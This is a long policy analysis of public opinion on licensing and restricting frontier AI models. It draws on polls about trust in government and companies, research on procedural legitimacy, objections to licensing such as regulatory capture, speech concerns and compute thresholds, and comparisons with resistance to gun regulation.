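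The majorities for oversight existed before the incidents, so the incidents can't have created them. Most people in all eleven countries wanted an independent authority at the time of Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, and most Americans already preferred board certification to no regulation in January 2025. The incidents may have strengthened that support or made people care more about it. The AI Policy Institute asked its June 2026 questions only weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it could find out fairly easily by repeating them word for word.

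## Does it matter whether people trust the regulator?

Trust in government seems to affect whom people want in charge of AI more than whether they want AI regulated. Most Americans doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, yet most also want it to act. The most detailed American study links trust in government to somewhat more support for restrictions, but only after accounting for how much people trust companies and AI. No major survey appears to have measured trust in an agency that would license frontier models, so the evidence is about trust in governments, companies and experts in general.

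### Low confidence and high demand

In January 2026, Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters and found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had at least some. Opinion had changed little since 2023. But *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in the network's May poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. If both figures were true at the same time, at least 40% of voters (63 + 77 − 100) doubted the government's ability and still wanted it to act urgently.

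Low confidence in the government may partly reflect a belief that it has done too little about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum held this belief, which gives people reason both to rate the government poorly and to want it to do more. Confidence was also higher among the president's supporters, so the question may partly measure approval of whoever is in office.

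Three other explanations are possible. People may distrust AI companies even more than the government. They may want an independent body to regulate AI. Or, when a pollster asks whether they support a rule, they may imagine a better regulator than the one they have.

### Trust and support in the AIMS survey

Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 AIMS survey to test whether trust is correlated with support for restrictions. They measured support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Both kinds of policy are harsher than licensing, and only the data-centre ban resembles a compute cap.

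The researchers measured trust in government by averaging answers to three questions: how much respondents trusted governments, whether governments had the power to regulate AI development, and whether they could enforce the rules effectively. Separate questions covered trust in AI companies and in the technology itself, such as chatbots and robots.

Bullock and colleagues then used regression to estimate how support varies with one factor among people who are alike on the others. The table gives their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. Trust in government and support for slowing AI both had a standard deviation of 1.56 points. A coefficient of 0.23 therefore means that a person whose trust was 1.56 points higher would typically score about 0.36 points higher on the 1-to-7 support scale.

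| Predictor | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, with risk included | Bans, with risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, three questions | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in government, direct question only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

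The figures in the second row come from separate regressions that used the direct question instead of the three-question measure. The other rows come from the main analysis. All the regressions also adjusted for age, sex, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI.

Perceived risk mattered far more than trust in government. When the analysis included both, the coefficient for perceived risk was about three times as large for views on slowing AI and about five times as large for views on bans. Adding perceived risk made trust in government less important, partly because the two overlap. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among people with equal trust in companies and AI, those who trusted government more also saw slightly more risk.

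The three-question measure is also a doubtful guide to trust. Respondents averaged 3.09 on the direct question, below the midpoint of 4, but 4.79 and 4.84 on the two questions about power. They apparently thought governments could regulate AI but did not much trust them to do it well. People who believe a rule would work have an obvious reason to support it, whatever they think of the officials in charge.

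When trust in government was measured with only the direct question, its coefficients were 0.09 or less, which is small by Bullock and colleagues' own standard. That question asked about governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems, so some respondents may have been thinking of governments using AI rather than regulating it. The study is therefore better evidence that belief in the government's power matters than that trust in a regulator does.

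### Why the raw correlation points the other way

Before any adjustments, people who trusted governments more were less likely to want AI restricted. Answers to the direct trust question correlated at −0.28 with support for slowing AI and −0.20 with support for bans. The three-question measure had essentially no correlation with either (−0.05 and −0.01).

People who trust one institution tend to trust others too. Answers to the direct question correlated at 0.68 with trust in AI companies and 0.62 with trust in AI technology. People who trust companies and AI see less need for restrictions, so a simple comparison of people with high and low trust in government mixes two opposing tendencies.

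A short calculation shows how an adjustment can reverse the sign. Suppose we want the relationship between trust in government (G) and support for slowing AI (S), holding only trust in companies (C) constant. If *r* is the correlation between two of these, the standardised coefficient is

β = (*r*(G,S) − *r*(G,C) × *r*(C,S)) / (1 − *r*(G,C)²)

For the three-question measure, the correlation with support is −0.05 and the correlation with trust in companies is 0.50. Trust in companies has a correlation of −0.41 with support. This gives

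β = (−0.05 + 0.50 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.21

Controlling for trust in AI technology as well raises the result to 0.23, which matches the published coefficient. This match confirms that the raw correlation was negative, because a correlation of +0.05 would have produced a coefficient of about 0.37.

Two neighbours, for example, might both distrust OpenAI. One thinks the government could control the company, while the other thinks the company's lobbyists would control the government. The first has more reason to support a restriction. A third neighbour trusts the government, OpenAI and chatbots, so he sees little reason to restrict AI. If a researcher compares only the first two, trust in government goes with more support for restrictions. Including many people like the third can hide or reverse that pattern.

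If a scandal damaged trust in the government alone, the positive coefficient suggests that support for restrictions might fall a little. If people also lost faith in companies and AI, the negative one suggests that support might rise. Both predictions assume that trust causes support, which a single survey can't establish. Support may instead cause trust, if people who already want AI slowed down convince themselves that governments can do it.

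### Why the seven-country survey found no link

Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict agreement that AI "requires regulation". Across the seven countries they studied, people with high trust scored 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with low trust, after adjustments for perceived risk, trust in technology firms and other characteristics. With the margin of error, the difference ranges from about −0.03 to 0.28, so it could be zero.

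This is compatible with the AIMS results because the questions were different. A person can believe that AI requires regulation without wanting her own government to write the rules, or wanting the rules to be strict. Trust should matter more for questions about slowing or banning AI development, because those policies demand much more of a government and two of the three AIMS questions on slowing AI mentioned government regulation.

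The two estimates may be similar in size. If people with low trust average 2 out of 7 and people with high trust average 6, the AIMS coefficient of 0.08 for the direct question would imply a gap of about 0.28 points in support for slowing AI. That is at the top of Lundgren and Tallberg's range, so their survey doesn't clearly rule out an effect the size of the American one.

Trust did matter when people chose who should write the rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred rules written by government to rules written by firms. Those with more trust in technology companies had a weaker preference, though even they slightly favoured government. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, but the results make sense, because trust is more relevant to choosing who writes the rules than to deciding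 whether to have them.

### Do people distrust companies more?

Americans don't consistently trust the government more than AI companies. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports an August survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of respondents did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% did not. But in the AIMS survey, which ended in July, respondents gave companies an average trust score of 3.42 and governments 3.09.

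Respondents also trusted companies more than the government in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), which surveyed about 2,000 Americans. Half trusted the companies developing AI to ensure proper guardrails, compared with 42% for federal agencies and 35% for elected officials in Washington. Fathom's summary gives the 35% as trust in the federal government as a whole, but the 42% is more relevant here because an agency would probably run a licensing system.

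Results like these make more sense once we look at what role each question gave the companies. People can hold companies responsible for AI safety and still want government regulation, just as a driver can hold a carmaker responsible for safe brakes and still want the government to test them. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 voters who should be "primarily responsible" for AI safety, and companies came first with 43%. In the same survey, 57% wanted significant government regulation of AI, 34% wanted some and 9% wanted minimal regulation. Even if everyone in that 9% named companies, at least 34% of voters must have named companies and also wanted some or significant regulation.

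Poll results also depend on which options people are given. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked who should oversee AI. The tech industry led with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together had 61%.

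The government gets much more support when a question sets it against AI companies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) shows a clear preference for government-led over company-led standards. In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it and AI companies disagree about safety, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

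| Survey | What the question asked | Government | Companies | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Whom do you trust to ensure proper guardrails? (each rated separately) | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% | 56% (experts) |
| Fox News, reported by Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | 61% (three options combined) | 28% | Not offered |
| Verasight, published April 2026 | Who should be primarily responsible for AI safety? | 28% | 43% | 26% |
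| Fox News, reported by Balara, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? (each rated separately) | 51% (federal) | 54% | Not offered |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should government or companies lead on standards? | 62% | 24% | Not offered |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 16% | Not offered |

Respondents tend to choose companies most often when asked about responsibility for safety, but they choose the government most often when asked about authority over the companies. A person could easily hold both views, and a licence combines company responsibility with government authority.

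On 18–19 June, days after the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's new models, Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a particular model was safe. Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) says Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, but omits the 56% who had no view on who should judge a frontier model, even when a real dispute was in the news. Among people who picked a side, about 68% chose the government.

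### Would people prefer an independent body?

Fathom's 2025 survey gives the most direct support for this explanation. In it, 56% of respondents trusted independent experts to ensure proper guardrails, 54% trusted independent organisations and 51% trusted nonprofits. Independent experts and nonprofits were again the most trusted in Fathom's 2026 survey.

The experts' lead over companies was fairly small in 2025, though. Only 22% of people trusted the experts "a lot", compared with 20% for companies. The gap in distrust was larger, with 33% distrusting the experts, compared with 42% for companies and 49% for federal agencies.

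The wording probably also added to the experts' lead. Fathom described them as "including those from groups representing the public interest", but didn't describe federal agencies in similarly favourable terms. Fathom also promotes independent organisations that would verify AI products, and its *New Poll* connects the 2026 findings to state bills that would create such a system. The ranking may still be right, but a pollster with no stake in the proposal might have found a smaller lead.

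In Verasight's June survey, 89% supported independent review, but in its April survey only 26% wanted a third party to be primarily responsible for AI safety. These results are consistent, because people can want outsiders to check a company's work without making them responsible for it. Gallup also reports majorities for both government regulation and independent expert testing, which suggests that people see the two as compatible.

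A licensing agency could legally rely on independent testers and still make the final decision itself. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by having the Commerce Department license the assessors. Greater trust in experts is therefore a reason to give them a role in licensing, and need not be a reason to oppose it.

In Fathom's 2025 survey, 44% of respondents trusted state agencies, only 2 points more than trusted federal ones. The AI Policy Institute found that half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, while 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

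#### The RAND survey

Sargent and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships came next, and more than half of the people who didn't answer "none of the above" chose one of these two. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

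Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, which is plausible because the question had no "don't know" option. But some respondents who chose it may have distrusted everyone on the list. They probably weren't rejecting oversight, since "no oversight necessary" was a separate option.

The bigger difficulty is the phrase "manage and operate", because running a frontier model is different from regulating one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, but electricity companies operate them. Someone might likewise want the federal government to license OpenAI's models without wanting civil servants to run them. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Americans would prefer a partnership to a federal regulator.

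People who cared more about oversight leaned towards public institutions. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring advanced AI, on a ten-point scale, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. Their odds of choosing the US government were about 12% higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. These percentages are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

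Support for a multinational partnership may depend on what it requires. In Fathom's 2026 survey, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it meant the United States would have to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). The RAND question did not mention ceding control, and respondents could easily have imagined a partnership led by the United States.

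### Are people imagining an ideal regulator?

The RAND survey provides some evidence that people seem to agree on the need for AI oversight more readily than on who should do it. Before choosing among institutions, respondents rated how important it was that a "responsible entity" should oversee the most capable AI, and 48% gave the highest score on a ten-point scale. The question gave the US government and a nonprofit organisation as examples, but the word "responsible" could already suggest a trustworthy regulator. When respondents then chose who should run the systems, "none of the above" was the most common answer. The change from overseeing to operating explains part of this difference.

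Verasight's question about a government veto has a similar weakness. In June, 80% supported federal authority to block a system "found to pose a risk". That wording leaves out the hardest part of a regulator's job, deciding whether the system is dangerous. A voter who thinks officials would get that decision wrong could still agree that they should block a dangerous model. She might be less supportive if told that the same officials would judge the evidence.

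However, people can support regulation without believing the regulator would be perfect. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 79% favoured the proposed test for AI programs that make decisions about people, although 69% found the warning about biased federal officials convincing. At least 48% must therefore have found the warning convincing and still favoured the test. The proposed test did not cover frontier models.

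Participants in Fathom's 2025 focus groups worried that government regulators lacked expertise and couldn't keep pace with AI. Unlike leaving AI unregulated, a licensing agency with its own engineers and a deadline for decisions might address these concerns.

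## What makes a restriction on AI seem legitimate?

People might think a licensing agency has no right to decide which AI models they can use, even if it is competent and well-meaning. Nobody appears to have tested what would change their minds, so the best evidence comes from studies of other decisions, such as court rulings, climate taxes and rules in Swedish schools. This evidence suggests that people accept a decision mostly because they like the result. A fair procedure usually increases acceptance only a little, although obvious rigging can reduce it by more.

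### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known advocate of the view that people care about how an authority reaches its decisions as well as what they get. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to believe an authority is appropriate, proper and just, so that they feel they ought to obey it and do so voluntarily.

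Much of his early evidence came from Chicago, where he surveyed 1,575 residents by telephone in 1984. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, analyses the 652 who had recently had more than superficial contact with the police or courts. Seven things independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly:

- how hard the authorities tried to be fair
- whether they were honest
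- whether they were polite and respected people's rights
- whether people could put their case and influence the decision
- the quality of the decision
- whether there was a way to correct errors
- whether the authorities were biased.

People's judgements about fairness explained their satisfaction far better than whether they had done well out of the encounter. On average, fairness judgements explained 24% of the variation that favourable results and treatment left unexplained, while favourable results and treatment explained only about 1% beyond fairness judgements. But this comparison overstates the importance of fair procedure, because the fairness judgements included whether people thought the outcome itself was fair.

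Tyler's theory predicts that an AI company would accept a refused licence more readily if officials heard its case, used good tests, did not favour its rivals and let it challenge mistakes. The prediction is less clear for ordinary users because they would only read about the refusal, whereas Tyler's respondents had dealt with the authorities in person.

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because people who value a fair hearing are easier to manipulate. For example, an agency could gain acceptance it didn't deserve by holding hearings that never changed a decision.

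### Input and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity* (2009) that shared beliefs about legitimacy make people feel obliged to follow rules they don't want, which reduces the need for inspections and punishments. This matters a great deal for a ban on publishing model weights, because once a file is on thousands of laptops, a government that can't rely on voluntary compliance has to search those laptops or stop enforcing the ban.

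Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) identifies two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, requires decisions to reflect what citizens want, usually through elections. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, requires a government to solve problems that people can't solve alone and to have safeguards against the abuse of power, such as independent courts. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, which includes Tyler's hearings and appeals.

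On this account, a refused licence has input legitimacy if an elected Congress created the agency and can overrule it. It has output legitimacy if the model really was dangerous, the refusal kept it out of use and a court could have stopped the agency from abusing its power. A restriction can have one without the other. For example, Congress might pass a compute cap by a large majority, but foreign developers might ignore it. Or officials might block a dangerous model using a power that nobody knowingly voted to give them.

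Scharpf's theory is about what would justify obedience, so it doesn't measure how much each source of legitimacy matters to the public. To measure that, researchers have to vary how a decision is made and see who accepts it.

### Liking the result

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 Swedish experiments on whether the way a decision is made affects people's willingness to accept it. In most of them, people read about a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and stated which outcome they preferred. They then learned the decision and whether politicians, experts or voters in a referendum had made it. In nine others, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to give to charity or spend on a party. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the process was and how willing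 they were to "accept and comply with" the decision.

The researchers used a model with two chains. A procedure can make people think the process was fair, which makes them more willing to accept the decision. A welcome outcome also makes the process seem fairer, and it increases acceptance directly. The total effects are

procedure = *A* × *B* + *E*

outcome = *C* × *B* + *D*

Here *A* is the effect of the procedure on perceived fairness, and *C* is the effect of a welcome outcome on it. *B* is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. *D* and *E* are the direct effects of the outcome and the procedure, respectively, on acceptance.

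In a further experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults considered a local ban on begging. With every scale running from 0 to 1, holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to councillors raised willingness to accept the decision by about 0.02 (0.123 × 0.467 − 0.034). Getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 0.42 (0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295). The referendum did seem fairer, and people who thought the process fair were more willing to accept the decision, but the referendum's effect through perceived fairness was only about 0.06 (0.123 × 0.467).

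The table converts some of the results into points on the seven-point acceptance scale.

| Experiment | Procedure tested | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 adults, religious symbols | Referendum instead of expert officials | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 299 adults, religious symbols | Referendum instead of elected politicians | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 118 students, class money | Discussion before experts decide | 0.1 | 1.1 |
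| 210 students, class money | Fair vote instead of a rigged one | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 adults, begging | Referendum instead of elected politicians | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Average of the 27 main experiments | Various | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of a decision's outcome as about twice that of the procedure used to reach it, but that ratio holds only where procedure had its largest effect. On a simple average of their results, the outcome mattered nearly eight times as much. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

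Twelve experiments varied how a vote, an expert decision or an elected body worked. The procedure had a statistically clear total effect on acceptance only in the experiment with the rigged vote, where the experimenter made the class vote again because he or she preferred the losing side. Letting people speak before experts decided made the process seem fairer but barely affected acceptance. An AI regulator may therefore have more to lose from visible favouritism than to gain from another public hearing.

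These results predict that if a model were refused a licence, people who wanted it would resent the decision and think the process unfair, while people who wanted it stopped would accept both the decision and the process. Broad support for regulation doesn't show how many people would be in each group, because someone among the 80% of Americans who want the government to be able to block a risky system could still be annoyed when it blocks a model they wanted.

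The experiments mostly used high-school students and single decisions with modest stakes. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years, which would matter to an agency that issues licences every month. They also distinguish policies that affect many people at once from decisions about one applicant, such as whether to grant a building permit. Most research on fair procedure has studied the second kind. Refusing an AI licence is both kinds of decision. Tyler's criteria may matter a lot to the developer, who is in a similar position to someone refused a building permit, but the Swedish results are probably the better guide to the reactions of millions of would-be users, for whom the refusal is a policy made by strangers.

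### Do people need to think a rule is fair and effective?

Research on climate policy suggests that it also matters whether people believe a policy is fair and effective. A meta-analysis pooled 89 datasets on opinion about climate taxes and laws, with 119,465 participants in 33 countries. Of the fifteen factors it compared, perceived fairness and perceived effectiveness were the most important, ahead of trust. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to opinion, and demographic characteristics were weakly related or almost unrelated to it.

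These are mostly correlations, and opposition may partly cause the judgments of unfairness. In the Swedish experiments, people who disliked a decision rated the same process as less fair, and people who dislike a carbon tax may call it unfair for the same reason.

The finding about effectiveness should carry over to AI, since few people have a reason to want a rule that won't work. The AIMS survey offers some evidence for this, because trust in government was more strongly linked to support for restrictions when the measure included the government's power to regulate and enforce. Knowledge and demographics had a similarly weak role in the German results on legal requirements for AI.

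No major survey appears to have asked whether a frontier licence or a compute cap would be fair, or to whom. Fairness also raises different questions for AI than for climate policy. People may ask whether a carbon tax charges poor households too much, while for an AI licence they might ask whether a small developer faces the same costs as Google. A release restriction might seem unfair if banks and government agencies could use a powerful model that the public couldn't. The climate results are therefore a good reason to ask about fairness in AI surveys, but they don't show how strongly fairness would be related to public support for AI restrictions.

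### Four objections to the rules

#### Large firms will write the rules to shut out rivals

One objection to AI licensing is that it could protect large companies from competition. A $5 million safety test is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a startup. Large companies may therefore welcome a licence, help design it and place their former employees in the agency that issues it, which economists call regulatory capture. The objection is easy to believe because OpenAI and Microsoft both endorsed licensing in 2023.

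In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 43% of Americans thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. In the same sample, 80% wanted the government to be able to block risky systems, so at least 23% of respondents must have supported that power while also thinking the companies' proposals were mainly self-serving.

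The best reply is a rule that doesn't help the companies people suspect. A licence can apply only to developers that spend very large sums on training, a threshold like the one SB 1047 would have set, and the agency can publish its meetings with companies and limit its hiring of their staff. These measures protect a small startup better than a well-funded challenger, such as an open-weight developer large enough to need a licence. People in the Swedish experiments reacted to a rigged vote, which suggests that such precautions are worthwhile.

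#### Officials will gain power over speech

An official who can block a model for helping people make weapons might one day block one for criticising the president. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports a January poll of 1,000 Americans in which 72% were at least somewhat worried that politicians could use limits on AI-generated content to silence their critics. Of all respondents, 41% were very or extremely concerned. In the same poll, 92% thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI.

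FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, asked about expression and AI-generated content, not licensing. In its poll, 72% were worried about the everyday use of AI and 72% about the government regulating human expression that uses AI, so at least 44% were worried about both.

Supporters of a licence can reply that it need not concern what anyone says. Congress could list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as help with biological weapons, and exclude a model's political opinions. Mark and Scher think the US First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. Even if it covered models, they expect courts to let the government require approval before release as an "administrative prior restraint", which can block publication in advance but gives applicants procedural safeguards. They are much less confident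 about classifying AI research as secret, which courts would presume to be unconstitutional.

The legal question remains open. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence for his encryption software, but Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent. A legal safeguard also can't remove every pressure on a developer. For example, a company waiting for a licence decision might quietly make its model less critical of the government.

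#### The threshold is arbitrary

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could get approval for a training run of 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP, but a run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The two models might be equally dangerous, and a smaller model with better training methods might be more dangerous than either. No major poll appears to have measured whether people mind this.

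The great advantage of a fixed line is that officials can't move it to help a friend. Letting them judge each model on its merits gives them more discretion, which strengthens the objections about capture and speech. Tyler describes the same problem in criminal sentencing, where judges can fit the punishment to the person only if they are free to treat similar crimes differently.

His Chicago results suggest that people care more about the quality of decisions than about consistent treatment. Quality was one of the seven things that independently affected judgements of fairness, while consistency was not, although four earlier studies had found consistency to be the main criterion. If the Chicago pattern holds for AI, equal treatment would be a weak defence of a threshold that catches harmless models.

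The best solution is to use the threshold to decide which models need a review, and the review to decide which models are dangerous. A harmless model above the threshold is then delayed but can still be released. Licensing can work this way, but under a strict compute cap the threshold is the final decision, so the objection that it is arbitrary is much more serious.

#### Foreign developers will escape

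If only one country restricts AI, its companies may move abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals, and a dangerous model may be built anyway. Scharpf describes this as a general problem for democracies in an open economy. Governments compete for mobile businesses, which limits the rules they can adopt and shifts burdens onto those who can't leave. In AI, a multinational might train its next model overseas while a university laboratory remained subject to the compute cap.

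A government can respond by regulating all AI models sold in its market, including foreign ones. Food importers have to meet domestic standards, and a foreign company could likewise need a licence to sell access to its model. This would work fairly well for models that run on a company's own servers. It would do little to control models whose weights anyone can download, and nothing to stop a foreign government from using a model itself.

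An international agreement would close more of these gaps but lose some legitimacy. Scharpf argues that moving decisions above the nation state may solve more problems while weakening citizens' control, especially where they don't feel part of the same political community. A Brazilian developer might have good reason to object to a limit negotiated in Washington and Beijing. In Fathom's survey, Americans became less keen on international cooperation when it required ceding control.

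People may accept a restriction more readily if they can get around it. Scharpf notes that a government needs less legitimacy when people can opt out, for example by going abroad to avoid a hospital waiting list. Similarly, a programmer who can switch to a foreign model has less reason to resent a domestic ban. But being able to switch also makes the ban less effective, so a calm public reaction wouldn't prove that a restriction was working.

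### Experiments and citizens' assemblies on AI

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a regulator held a hearing, gave reasons or allowed an appeal when it restricted a model. In the closest one, Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether government or firms wrote an AI rule.

Researchers have more often studied AI as the decision-maker. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an online experiment that compared existing EU decision-making with decisions by AI alone and with a mixture of the two. Participants thought the existing arrangements were the most democratic, but rated the mixture just as highly for the quality of its process and results. AI alone came last on every measure. This is a reason for a licensing agency not to let software make its final decisions, but it doesn't show how people judge a human regulator of AI.

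*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) looked at whether people accept group decisions that go against them, under several procedures. Participants wanted to see how the decision was made, and one asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Another admitted that winning mattered: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". These comments illustrate why people might want reasons, but they can't show how much reasons affect acceptance.

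Citizens' assemblies are another way to involve the public. Organisers usually choose a few dozen people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. Rose (2026) cites the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI as examples in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. He argues that such schemes can rebuild trust, but gives no results from either.

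Rose, who works for IBM and previously worked on public engagement at Meta, bases his case partly on evidence from Taiwan. He cites its former digital minister, Audrey Tang, who credits reforms including new digital tools with raising citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also changed its government in those years and had early success against Covid-19, so the rise doesn't show what an assembly on AI would achieve.

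An assembly would probably do more to inform a rule than to persuade the losing side to accept it. Across eight of the Swedish experiments, even replacing expert officials with a direct vote raised acceptance by an average of only about 0.4 points out of 7. In an assembly, almost everyone affected by the decision has no vote. Its recommendations could still be useful, because they would show whether ordinary people who had spent several days on the subject preferred a licence to a cap.

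### One refusal, decided in two ways

Suppose a federal agency refuses to license a new model because the model helped testers plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Of every 100 people who hear about the refusal, 40 wanted the model and 60 didn't.

In the first version, the agency decides in private and sends the company a confidential letter. The public learns only that the model won't be released. In the second, the agency publishes its reasons and a summary of the tests, without the details that would help someone make the virus. The company can reply, and an independent panel hears its appeal within 60 days.

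The Swedish averages give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that under the secret procedure, people who wanted the model rate their acceptance at 3 out of 7 and the others rate theirs at 5, for an average of 4.2. If the open procedure adds the typical 0.3 points for everyone, the average rises to 4.5, but the people who wanted the model are still well below the midpoint, at 3.3.

Published reasons might also change what people want, which the Swedish experiments did not test. A man who was looking forward to the model might read about the virus and decide that he doesn't want it released. If 15 of the 40 changed their minds and each moved up by 2 points, the average would rise by another 0.3, as much as the effect of the fairer procedure. Reasons may therefore matter most as evidence that the agency was right. They would also help the restriction seem effective, since people can't judge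 whether a refusal prevented harm if they don't know what the harm was.

Other research gives some support to explaining decisions. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, although people on the losing side were reluctant to believe that the politicians had listened. In *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out that most research stops at the moment of decision, even though what a government does next can still affect legitimacy. Their Swedish report, *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), applies the idea to school closures, which also take away something people already use.

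The appeal would matter most to the company, which would have a chance to correct an error (one of Tyler's seven criteria) and a reason to argue with the agency instead of moving abroad. The Commerce Department's confidential order to Anthropic in June 2026 was much closer to the secret version.

Openness also has drawbacks. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and a model could be out of date by the time a long appeal ended. A summary that leaves out dangerous details may also leave out the facts that would persuade a sceptic. In Verasight's June survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, but the question didn't mention that some results might be dangerous to publish. An independent panel with access to the secret evidence could check what the public can't see. The panel would need the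 power to overturn refusals, and the agency could publish how often it was used, which would help people tell a real appeal from the sort of empty one MacCoun's warning suggests.

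## Do people resist these rules less than gun, climate or health rules, and why?

So far, people have resisted AI rules less than gun, climate or health rules. Many Americans see owning a gun as part of who they are, but few people seem to feel that way about AI, and most voters wouldn't have to do anything if a law made OpenAI apply for a licence. Weak resistance doesn't guarantee strong support, though. Background checks on gun buyers get 80% to 90% support in polls, yet Maine's voters rejected them in 2016. AI licensing would probably also do worse in a vote than in polls.

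### How identity creates resistance

A policy is identity-bound when its burden falls on people who see the regulated thing as part of who they are. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls the way such people treat evidence "identity-protective cognition". One woman's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, but she could lose her friends' respect if she disagrees with them. She therefore has good reason to share their view and, perhaps without realising it, to look for flaws in any study that suggests they are wrong. As a result, the same evidence can drive people further apart, whereas it would tend to move them in the same direction if they only weighed a policy's benefits against its drawbacks.

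Identity also gives people a reason to organise. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that the National Rifle Association (NRA) deliberately built an identity for gun owners and then used it to mobilise them. According to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, he read 422 editorials on gun control published in the NRA's magazine between 1930 and 2008, and more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers. In 80% of the editorials, the NRA promoted a group identity. It called gun owners "law-abiding" and "patriotic", and supporters of regulation "fanatic" or "Communist".

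Lacombe's own account, *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017), reports that nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used similar language about "us gun owners". The letters changed as the editorials' themes changed over the decades. People who wrote in favour of regulation rarely described themselves as a group, and fewer than a quarter mentioned what the laws would mean for their own identity.

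The NRA may partly have repeated what its members already thought, and Lacombe accepts that it borrowed themes from rural life and military service. But it could also make a narrow rule seem like a threat to every gun owner. According to CJR, a journalism magazine, an NRA editorial on a gun-show bill warned that such laws "will ultimately touch every one of us".

Owning a gun is not enough to produce this reaction. Lacombe and Howat measured gun-owner identity separately from gun ownership and found that identity strongly predicted people's views on gun laws, how much they cared about those laws and whether they acted against them. Contact with the NRA and social activities involving guns were associated with a stronger identity. By the same reasoning, using ChatGPT every day need not make someone oppose AI licensing.

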